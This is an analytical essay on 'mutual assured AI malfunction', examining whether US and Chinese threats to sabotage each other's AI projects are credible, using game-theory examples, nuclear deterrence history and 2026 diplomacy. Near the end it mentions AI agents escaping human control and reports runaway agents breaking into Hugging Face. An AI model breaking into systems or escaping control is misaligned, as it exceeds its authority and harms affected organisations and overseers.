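MIRI's example of American policy on Taiwan shows another difference. Washington won't say whether it would fight for the island, but a Chinese invasion would be obvious to everyone, so the only doubt is about the response. Under MAIM, there would also be doubt about whether the rival had done anything to warrant a response.

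The grid example may count against MAIM. If fear of an American nuclear response stops China from attacking the American grid, it should also make China hesitate to attack American AI data centres. Vague threats would then protect AI projects from sabotage at least as well as they hold those projects back. China may also have left the grid alone for other reasons, such as the difficulty of an attack or the lack of a good occasion for one.

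### Accepting the consequences

The RAND critics most doubt that anyone would carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) published their response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within days of the MAIM proposal. As Mazarr restates their case, neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might also be able to block the attack. Each government would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough, a situation *Seeking stability* calls a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

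The point about hundreds of targets is a persuasive objection to threats of physical strikes, though the model of delays from strikes assumes several dozen targets. The objection doesn't cover cyberattacks and embargoes, which don't require bombers, so it can't show that every MAIM threat is empty. The point about instability applies to all MAIM threats.

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which they say works because of seven features that make retaliation almost certain. Hendrycks and Khoja object that this is the wrong test. A nuclear power waits for an attack and then retaliates, but a state that sabotages an AI project acts before the danger arrives. It therefore needs neither weapons that survive a first strike nor proof of who attacked whom. The right-hand column gives a judgement of whether each difference still matters if Hendrycks and Khoja are right.

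| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Does it still matter if sabotage is preventive? |
|---|---|---|
| A nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line | AI progress has no equivalent | Yes, though less if progress is slow |
| The victim can see missiles coming | A state could hide its progress | Yes |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers could disguise themselves | Yes, for bargaining and for avoiding the wrong war |
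| Some weapons survive a first strike | Unclear for AI | Hardly |
| Retaliation nearly always gets through | Sabotage may fail | Yes |
| Weapons rarely escape their owner's control | Advanced AI might | It gives rivals another motive for sabotage |
| Both sides understand the arrangement | They do not yet | Yes |

The reply clearly succeeds on the survival of weapons, but only partly on attribution. An unexplained failure can slow a project whoever caused it, but the victim may blame the wrong state. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't hope to compete. If Russia did so and Washington blamed Beijing, China would face retaliation despite its restraint.

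The most important objection, which the reply doesn't address, is that the threatened state can deter the saboteur too. Wildeford and Delaney point to America's 2018 nuclear posture review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The review doesn't name cyberattacks, but it mentions "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on infrastructure. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could threaten massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects and make those projects harder to hit. China might then prefer the risk of American dominance, which may never happen, to the risk of starting a nuclear war.

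Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage would be self-defence, because the real aggressor is the state that seeks total dominance. They expect governments to accept this as they come to understand the stakes, just as they came to accept a nuclear doctrine that would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a plausible account of how norms change, but a government whose data centres have just been sabotaged is unlikely to agree that it was the aggressor.

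The surviving projects may also become harder to attack. RAND researchers now openly recommend this. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to disperse and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI infrastructure more resilient. If either state took this advice, each data centre it protected would weaken the other's threats.

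### When restraint brings no reward

A threat can also fail because the rival expects sabotage even if it complies. Borghard and Lonergan list reassurance among the requirements of coercion, meaning that the target has to expect the harm to stop if it complies. Without that reassurance, a government has no reason to slow its project down and a good reason to hide it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to show how this could happen. It starts with a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. The payoffs below are an invented example, with China's second in each pair.

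| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **America sabotages** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 4 by sabotaging and 3 by holding back. If China sabotages, America gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by holding back. America does better by sabotaging in both cases, and so does China, so each ends up with 1 when both could have had 3. Both states also sabotage in Root's single-round game, even though cooperation brings the most economic growth.

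Such a world has plenty of sabotage and very little deterrence, because neither state makes its attacks depend on what the other does. Real rivals interact repeatedly and can reward restraint, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. But each must be able to see that the other is holding back, which is Arnold's problem again. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise this and recommend inspections and continuing talks between governments. Without measures like these, a state could believe all its rival's threats and still see no point in giving way.

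### What Delaney's estimate depends on

Delaney puts rough numbers on these doubts for the Chinese threat. He estimates a 70% chance that China would fear an American superintelligence, a 60% chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60% chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three would happen.

He can multiply the three figures because each later one is the probability of that step if the earlier steps have happened. The steps don't have to be independent, though he describes them as largely so. The figures are also connected because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. If a convincing US promise to retaliate cut both of the later figures to 40%, the result would fall to 11%.

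Delaney's first figure is a forecast about Chinese opinion. He expects China to grow much more aware of what advanced AI could do, but reports that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most accounts agree that Chinese experts don't think China is approaching a point of serious disadvantage. They regard the contest as gradual and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A government that isn't afraid of falling fatally behind has little reason to risk a war, so China's threat is probably weaker today than the 70% implies.

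By the same figures, the chance that China both fears American dominance and carries out damaging attacks is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. That is made up of a 25% chance that the United States then backs down and a 17% chance that it doesn't. So for every three cases in which sabotage works, there are about two in which it leads to a confrontation between nuclear powers.

Delaney's 25% estimate, however, seems to leave out the case in which deterrence works best, where the United States believes the threat and never races, so China has no need to attack. Delaney mentions this possibility, but his second step requires attacks to have taken place. The true chance that fear of sabotage restrains the United States could therefore be higher than 25%, even if all three of his guesses are right.

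### A United States that has fallen behind

The same questions arise if China takes the lead. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, considers that possibility in the center's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at a wide variety of tasks. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that it is close or already exists, and examines the choices each government would face when both are pursuing it, when one is about to get it, when only one has it and when both do.

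A state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, according to passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Stokes thinks cyberattacks might not lead to large-scale retaliation. According to the Bulgarian news site Dir.bg, his reason is that states already accept them to some extent as normal behaviour short of war. He lists bombing as the last and most dangerous option, and says it would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed.

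The published recommendations are milder than the headlines, which presented this as a proposal to bomb China. CNAS advises Washington to hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene, and to prepare to steal or copy the technology if China gets it first. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports that Stokes said at an online event that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should work out what intelligence would justify such action. That suggests no agreed standard exists yet, and it is hard to make a threat convincing before deciding what would trigger it.

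Stokes also argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. This weakens the case for an early attack. If the leader needs years to benefit from its lead, a rival can wait, spy and catch up.

Chinese commentators reacted angrily. The editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* in Global Times, a Communist Party tabloid, compared talk of attacking civilian infrastructure to terrorism and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also stressed how close CNAS is to the government and warned that such ideas could become policy. Guancha, a nationalist Chinese-language news site, ran an article whose headline called the idea extremely reckless. The article objected to treating a technology that does not yet exist as grounds for attacking Chinese civilian infrastructure, and said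 this would push technological competition towards open war.

These articles are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, since outrage at an American think tank is useful propaganda whether or not anyone in Beijing is worried. But they show how a threat made in the name of stability can look from the other side. The Global Times warned that governments could label any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids a strategic threat. A reader who accepted that would conclude that China needed stronger defences, and would have no reason to think slowing down would make it safer.

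The reaction also bears on whether norms are changing. Wildeford and Delaney argue that most people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as unthinkable. The criticism of Stokes supports them, and some of it came from outside China. TechRadar asked whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres. But a well-connected Washington think tank has now publicly discussed bombing data centres, which is roughly how Hendrycks and Khoja would expect a norm to begin to shift.

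Chinese strategists' usual term for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers forcing a rival to do something. Fiona Cunningham argues in *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (2025) that Beijing developed cyberattacks, along with conventional missiles and anti-satellite weapons, to gain leverage over stronger opponents without relying on nuclear threats it might not want to carry out. Sabotage of an AI project would fit this approach, though her argument is about war and crises in general.

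### Who has more to fear from retaliation

A state with better means of sabotage than its rival may still make the less believable threat. Suppose a government will attack a rival's AI project if and only if the expected benefit, *q* × *s* × *D*, is greater than the harm from retaliation, *C*. Here *q* is the chance that the rival is about to gain dominance, *s* is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and *D* is the harm of being dominated.

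State A's sabotage has only a 50% chance of working, but A would lose just a tenth of *D* to retaliation, so it will attack if *q* is above 20%. State B's sabotage always works, but B would lose 40% of *D* to retaliation, so it will attack only if *q* is above 40%. After an intelligence alarm like the earlier one, the chance that the danger is real is 32%, so A attacks and B does not. A rival that understood this would take A's threat more seriously than B's, even though B's weapon is much better.

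Neither the United States nor China is more exposed in every respect. If the United States sabotaged Chinese AI through cyberspace, China could retaliate against poorly defended American utilities, whose networks its hackers have had access to for years. Americans could lose water or electricity over an operation most of them had never heard of. A president might well hesitate to order the sabotage for that reason, and China's leaders would know that. Even with excellent access to Chinese AI developers, American agencies could still struggle to convince China that they would use it.

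China has more to fear from a physical conflict. Most of its missiles that can reach the American mainland are built for nuclear warheads, so even a limited Chinese strike on an American data centre could look like the start of a nuclear war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China about 600. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States has made no such promise, so an American threat to escalate after an attack on its AI projects would at least be consistent with its stated policy.

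Retaliation deters a state less if it expects to lose everything by not acting. A few days without electricity or a trade embargo is minor compared with permanent subjection. This is Hendrycks and Khoja's best argument for the credibility of MAIM, and it also suggests that the state that is behind, currently China, has the stronger motive to carry out a threat.

The argument is much weaker once retaliation could include nuclear weapons, because the saboteur would be risking its survival to protect its survival. China's threat is therefore most believable for deniable cyberattacks and embargoes, where retaliation would probably stay limited, and least believable for strikes on American soil. An American threat to strike the Chinese mainland is somewhat easier to believe, but China's 600 warheads are more than enough to make a president reconsider.

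## Whether deterrence needs parity

Whether two states must be roughly equal to deter each other depends on what they would have to be equal in. This matters because neither the United States nor China is ahead in every means of sabotage.

### Three kinds of parity

Two rivals have parity in ability to attack if their hackers, missiles and supply-chain leverage are about equally effective. They have parity in vulnerability if the same attack would set back both AI projects about equally. They have parity in AI capability if their best systems can do roughly the same things.

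Two states can have one kind of parity without the others. For example, two states with equally skilled hackers have parity in their ability to attack, but if one trains its models at a single site and the other at twenty, the first is much more vulnerable. The United States and China are fairly close in AI capability, since their best models are only months apart. They are further apart in vulnerability, because China has much less compute and would find it harder to replace any it lost.

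The danger to a state's project depends on how well its rival can attack and how vulnerable the state is. Even mediocre hackers can seriously threaten a state that hardly defends itself. Parity in AI capability instead affects how much each state could gain by racing, and how much it would mind if both stopped where they are.

### Enough weapons to retaliate

Many nuclear strategists concluded during the Cold War that a state could deter a rival with more weapons if it had enough to retaliate. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, defined "assured destruction" as the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The size of the Soviet arsenal mattered to this standard only because it affected how many American weapons would survive.

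McNamara later wrote that the United States had about 17 times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. He and President Kennedy still did not consider a nuclear attack, because some Soviet weapons would have got through.

Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way in crises between nuclear powers. But *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, found that having nuclear weapons did not make a state's coercive threats more successful. A bid for AI dominance would probably cause a crisis in which each state waited for the other to back down, so Kroenig's finding is a reason not to dismiss parity altogether.

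*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as its precedent for preserving mutual vulnerability. The treaty limited each superpower to two missile defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site.

Even a small defence can upset deterrence. Suppose a state has 1,000 missiles and its rival can shoot down 80. If the state fires them all, 920 get through. But if the rival strikes first and destroys 900, it can shoot down 80 of the remaining 100, and only 20 get through. The rival might therefore be tempted to strike first, and the state to strike even earlier. By limiting their defences, the two governments protected each other's ability to retaliate.

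On the same day, the two countries signed an interim agreement that let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missiles while the United States had 1,054. The Nixon administration could accept this because America had more warheads and bombers. Congress approved the agreement but asked that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union, which suggests that politicians may insist on parity even where deterrence doesn't need it.

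### A threshold for restraint

In an invented example, racing without interference is worth 1 to a state, racing and suffering effective sabotage is worth −0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.4. If the chance of effective sabotage is *s*, racing is worth (1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × (−0.5) on average, or 1 − 1.5*s*. This is more than 0.4 only if *s* is below 0.4, so a state races below that threshold and holds back above it. Two states can therefore face unequal chances of sabotage and still deter each other, as long as both chances are above 0.4.

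| Chance that B sabotages A's project | Chance that A sabotages B's project | Value of racing for A | Value of racing for B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | The threats are equal, and both states race |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.10 | −0.35 | The threats are unequal, and both states hold back |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.55 | −0.35 | Only B has reason to hold back |

In the second row, B has the weaker threat and probably more to fear from retaliation. If that fear halves the chance that B will act, A faces a threat of 0.3 instead of 0.6 and decides to race, as in the third row. Once A races, B loses its reason for holding back too.

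If fear of retaliation halved A's threat instead, the threat would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, which is still enough to deter B. A state with ability to spare can still deter a rival that doubts its will. Inequality therefore matters mainly because it can make the weaker state too afraid to act.

The threshold also depends on AI capability, because a state that is behind may dislike an agreement that keeps it there. For example, two states might stand to gain and lose the same amounts by racing, but the laggard values mutual restraint at only 0.1, while the leader values it at 0.7 because it keeps its lead. The laggard will then race unless the chance of sabotage is above 0.6, whereas a 0.2 chance is enough to stop the leader.

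### The state that is behind

Fear of domination can make up for the laggard's weaker weapons by making it more willing to use them. Suppose the laggard's sabotage would work half the time and the laggard is 90% likely to carry it out. The leader's sabotage would work 90% of the time, but the leader is only 40% likely to carry it out. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a threat of 0.45 for the laggard and 0.36 for the leader, so only the laggard's exceeds the original threshold.

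A one-sided threat of sabotage helps deter the leader but leaves the laggard free to race. Delaney thinks the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. But he also expects that if China were worried enough to attack, it would be willing to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. If he is right, a one-sided threat could lead both countries to negotiate limits.

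The leading state sometimes has a motive to attack too. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when America was far ahead, and that the British philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack happened, so these cases show that a leading state can fear a weaker rival's rise, but not that it will act on that fear.

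The laggard may also feel less threatened than the argument assumes. Delaney points out that China might expect to stay close behind the United States, especially if it could keep stealing American model weights. It would then have little reason to start a dangerous confrontation. But China's shortage of compute might still leave it behind, because it could run far fewer copies of the same model.

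### Strengths of different kinds

China has access to American public infrastructure, while the United States and its allies control the best chips. These strengths can offset each other, but they work differently. Withholding chips can delay China's AI project, whereas turning off a city's water mainly punishes the public.

Punishment can make up for a poor chance of stopping the project. In the original example, the United States would race if China had only a 30% chance of sabotaging American AI. But if the sabotage came with blackouts that raised America's loss from 0.5 to 2, racing would be worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1, and America would do better to hold back. China would also have to be willing to cause the blackouts, which Washington might doubt.

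These strengths also work at different speeds. China might be able to disrupt a utility suddenly, whereas a chip embargo mostly works slowly. The two might seem balanced over several years but very unbalanced in a week-long crisis.

A balance between different kinds of capability is also harder to negotiate. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could at least count each other's missile silos from satellites, even if they disagreed about how many bombers were worth how many missiles. States cannot count a rival's hidden footholds in computer networks in the same way.

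### Defences that improve with AI

A threat that deters today may stop working if the leader uses its AI to improve its defences. Barnett and Scher worry that states could eventually run out of ways to sabotage each other, as they use up their existing methods and their rivals strengthen their defences.

For example, if better defences cut a threat by a tenth every three months, a threat of 0.6 would fall below the 0.4 threshold after a year, and a threat of 0.9 after two years. The state with the weaker threat could deter its rival for less time and would know its position was getting worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that a rival may be tempted "to act before their window closes".

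In practice the threat may not fall so steadily. AI helps attackers too, a lead of a few months in AI gives the leader only that long to prepare, and much of the power equipment that data centres rely on is slow to patch. The rival can also sabotage the leader's project before the leader has built the AI that would protect it.

Physical threats would probably remain effective longer than cyber threats. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. If AI made networks nearly impossible to break into, a frightened rival might have only missiles left, which are easier to demonstrate but far more dangerous to use. Better cybersecurity could therefore reduce the number of attacks but make the remaining ones worse.

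### Russia and other saboteurs

Comparing only the United States and China can also miss threats from other states. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its project to be disabled if any rival considers the project an unacceptable risk. If China had a 30% chance of sabotaging an American project and Russia independently had a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. That is above the original threshold, though neither threat would be enough alone.

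Russia is much harder to include in mutual deterrence because it has no leading AI project that the United States could threaten in return. Washington would have to rely on deterrence by punishment, threatening something else instead. Russia also need not respect a bargain between Washington and Beijing. If Russian hackers kept attacking American AI after the United States had agreed to slow down, Washington would benefit less from restraint and might start racing again.

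China may also face more than one saboteur, but the United States and its allies would probably share intelligence and access. Their threats to China would then be less independent of each other than China's and Russia's threats to the United States, so the allies would add less to the danger China faces than they would if they acted independently.

### Two opposed lists of policies

Delaney gives one list of policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race to superintelligence, and another for people who prefer the race. The last column is a judgement about how each policy would affect vulnerability or the will to attack.

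| Preferred outcome | Delaney's policy | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Build data centres in remote places, away from important military and civilian infrastructure | Keeps them vulnerable and makes an attack less deadly |
| MAIM | Do not pursue security level 5, the highest level | Keeps American projects vulnerable and visible to rivals |
| MAIM | Make China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence and more worried about them | Strengthens China's will to attack |
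| MAIM | Draw up war plans for halting a rival's AI development | Makes the rival's project more vulnerable |
| American race | Harden data centres and invest in training spread across many sites | Makes American projects less vulnerable |
| American race | Persuade China that the United States won't use a decisive lead to crush it | Weakens China's will to attack |
| American race | Commit credibly to severe retaliation for sabotage | Weakens China's will to attack |

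Some policies appeal to both groups. Delaney recommends research on how to verify an agreement, more work on making AI safe, and efforts to make American officials more aware of the risks.

In the second list, hardening conflicts with reassurance, because China would find it hard to believe that America had no plan to dominate it while America was burying its data centres. The first list is politically difficult, because a president would have to leave some of the country's most valuable companies open to foreign attack. The ABM Treaty shows that governments can accept vulnerability, but both superpowers accepted it together, and effective missile defences were expensive and very difficult to build.

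*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) describes five security levels for protecting model weights from theft. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 3 criminal gangs and many insiders, and level 5 the most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority for them. A developer at level 5 would also be much harder to spy on, and probably harder to sabotage through its networks.

### Why hardening can prompt an early attack

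If one state hardens its AI project and its rival does not, the rival may attack before the hardening is complete. Suppose the first state has a 30% chance of eventually bidding for dominance, which would do its rival 100 units of harm. A sabotage attack today has a 60% chance of preventing the bid, but retaliation would do the attacker 15 units of harm. Once the first state has hardened its project, the attack's chance of success will fall to 10%.

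| What the rival does | Expected harm to the rival if the project stays exposed | Expected harm to the rival if hardening is under way |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | 27 | 27 |
| Waits to see whether there is a bid | 16.5 | 30 |

If the state's project stays exposed, the rival does better to wait, because it can attack later and needs to do so only in the 30% of cases where there is a bid. If the state is hardening the project, a later attack would no longer be worth the retaliation. Waiting would then leave the rival with a 30% chance of suffering the full 100-unit loss, so attacking now is slightly better.

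The result depends on the numbers. If the chance of a bid were 20%, the rival would wait, because the expected harm would be 23 from attacking now and 20 from waiting. Reassurance could prevent an early attack if the rival believed it. *Against racing to AGI* lists preventive war among the dangers of a race, and describes it as particularly plausible when the racing state can't convincingly promise not to use AI for domination.

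Bunkers are the most dangerous kind of hardening in this respect because they take so long to build. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre could take three to five times as long as an ordinary one, so an 18-month project could take four and a half to seven and a half years. A rival would have years to notice the work and sabotage it. Software fixes are much quicker and usually invisible from outside, so the rival may not know that it is losing its chance to attack.

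Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rumours of a bunker could cause trouble even if nobody was building one. But if both states hardened their projects at the same speed, neither would expect to be left exposed to a protected rival, so each would have less reason to attack early. MAIM would probably still fail, because both states would end up safe enough from sabotage to race.

### Security that stops thieves but not saboteurs

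Barnett and Scher argue that a world of mutual sabotage largely requires leading AI projects to have security strong enough to prevent proliferation to non-state groups but weak enough to let rival states watch and sabotage each other. On RAND's scale, that would probably mean stopping at about level 3. Delaney recommends against level 5 with the same aim, because he thinks a rival that can use cyberattacks would be less likely to resort to missiles.

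One objection to deliberate weakness is that it invites theft. A rival that can get into a developer's systems to spoil a training run may be able to copy the finished model instead. The developer also can't choose who exploits its weaknesses. A flaw left open for China is also open to Russia and North Korea, and a stolen model could spread to criminals if the thief protected it badly.

If China stole American models, the two states would be closer in AI capability, and China would have less reason to fear American dominance. Theft could therefore make relations more stable in one way. But few American companies would spend billions of dollars on models they expected China to copy, and Washington would be unlikely to tolerate the theft for the sake of stability.

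It may be possible to prevent theft without preventing all sabotage. A developer could limit its most sensitive machines to sending 100 kilobytes a second to the outside world. Copying a one-terabyte model at that speed would take about 116 days, during which someone might notice. The limit would protect algorithms less well, because a thief could send a few pages of notes in a second. It would not stop a saboteur from turning off the cooling, because that does not require copying anything.

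Barnett and Scher also ask how to make projects open to sabotage only "by the right actors". Hendrycks and colleagues briefly mention one possibility, a joint off-switch. Each government might be able to stop the other's project without breaking into it, so developers could have excellent security against everyone else. But a state close to a breakthrough could disconnect the switch, and an outsider who learned to trigger it could shut down the project. No one has built such a device, and both governments would need a great deal of confidence in it.

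### Home production, dispersal and eviction

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both preserving mutual vulnerability and making more advanced chips in the United States, which would leave the country less vulnerable to embargoes. These recommendations don't strictly conflict, because a data centre full of American-made chips is as easy to sabotage as one full of Taiwanese-made chips. But domestic production would weaken one of China's most powerful threats, which is to halt chip production in Taiwan.

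It would also take years, so China would have time to see that threat weaken. But once American AI no longer depended on Taiwan, China would have less reason to attack the island's factories over AI. China's own chip industry could similarly reduce American leverage. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

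Spreading a project across many sites makes physical sabotage harder because an attacker has to hit more targets. If an attack on any one site has a 90% chance of success, the chance of disabling all of ten independent sites is only 35%. The attacker would probably have to launch a much larger attack, which would be more likely to start a war. Dispersal also makes it harder for a rival to see what a state is doing and for inspectors to check whether the state is complying with an agreement.

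Building data centres in remote places makes the threat of attack more credible without making it more destructive. A large data centre in a desert is still easy to find and attack, but an attack would kill fewer people. Remote siting is also one of the few measures that would help to preserve MAIM and would still make sense if deterrence failed.

Evicting Volt Typhoon and other intruders from American utilities would mainly reduce China's ability to punish the American public. The United States would have less to fear from Chinese retaliation, so its threats against Chinese AI would be more credible. China's threats would weaken unless it had other access. Eviction could therefore make deterrence more one-sided, but protecting civilians from blackouts is a good enough reason to do it.

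An intruder who expects to lose access may be tempted to use it first, as Israel reportedly did with Hezbollah's pagers. China is less likely to do this with its access to American utilities, because hackers can often break in again and China would gain little by turning the utilities off in peacetime. The temptation would be greater if it were losing access during a crisis.

### A red line for utilities

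*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026), an article from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a red line against hacking into civilian systems that have no value for espionage. The hackers' presence would be enough to establish a violation, so investigators would not have to prove that they meant harm. Vish points out that all members of the United Nations, including China, have repeatedly affirmed a peacetime norm against deliberately harming civilian critical infrastructure. Her red line would also forbid preparing for such harm.

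Vish argues that holding infrastructure at risk in peacetime is inherently destabilising. If that applies to all infrastructure, it contradicts MAIM, which requires states to prepare attacks on each other's AI projects long before they use them. The two ideas are compatible only if states can attack AI projects without preparing to attack public utilities. This would be difficult, since Hendrycks and colleagues include nearby power plants among the possible targets. It would be easier if AI projects had their own power stations and cooling systems.

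The United States would also have to decide whether to obey the rule itself. If American agencies hold Chinese power grids at risk, as strategists have suggested they should, Beijing would presumably demand that they leave too. Neither government could easily confirm that the other had left, because a network with a hidden foothold looks much the same from outside as one without.

Enforcement is another weakness. Joe Biden warned Russia in 2021 that the United States would respond if Russia kept sheltering ransomware gangs. Vish writes that the US government turned its attention to Ukraine the next year, and that by 2023 ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had resurged but the promised response had not come. She wants the government to prepare penalties that it can easily apply and lift, such as blocking more imports linked to forced labour or intercepting sanctioned oil on its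 way to China.

These penalties would be less dangerous than a retaliatory cyberattack, but they could upset other negotiations. The United States and China have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A government that wanted to protect the truce might leave the hacking of a few utilities unpunished, and Chinese leaders would probably expect it to.

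### The US-China AI channel

In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

The US-China AI incident channel seems to be mainly about accidents and criminals. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that escape human control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.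 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says possible incidents also include deliberate attacks using AI. Neither government is publicly known to have offered to limit sabotage of the other's AI projects.

A channel for accidents could still help prevent a conflict over sabotage. If runaway American agents broke into a Chinese AI developer, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Beijing might think that Washington had ordered an attack. The channel would let American officials explain what had happened. But a state that had deliberately attacked could tell the same story, so officials would have to provide evidence, such as records of what the agents did, and these might reveal secrets about the developer. Triolo thinks the channel's durability will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

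On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed to create a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public statements a week later still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

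Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and for AI always to remain under human control. The two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Nuclear strategists use that phrase for a situation where neither side gains by striking first, but Beijing seems to mean good relations more generally. The account doesn't mention sabotage or cyberattacks, so it gives no grounds for reading the phrase as a promise to accept mutual vulnerability.

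Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding might make an automatic military response to sabotage less likely, but a human can still order a cyberattack on a data centre.

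It is unclear whether the separate AI talks promised for November took place. Washington is still trying to stay ahead. It tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent described an American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the limited results in September may already be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

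If relations improved, a ban on putting AI data centres in bunkers would be one of the easier limits to check. Barnett and Scher raise the possibility of an international ban that would also cover submarines. Satellites have a fair chance of spotting the years of digging and the cooling equipment that a large underground site would need, whereas inspectors can't easily tell from outside whether a developer has fixed its software. Such a ban would resemble the ABM Treaty more than a limit on cybersecurity would, because it would preserve vulnerability to foreign governments without making theft easier.
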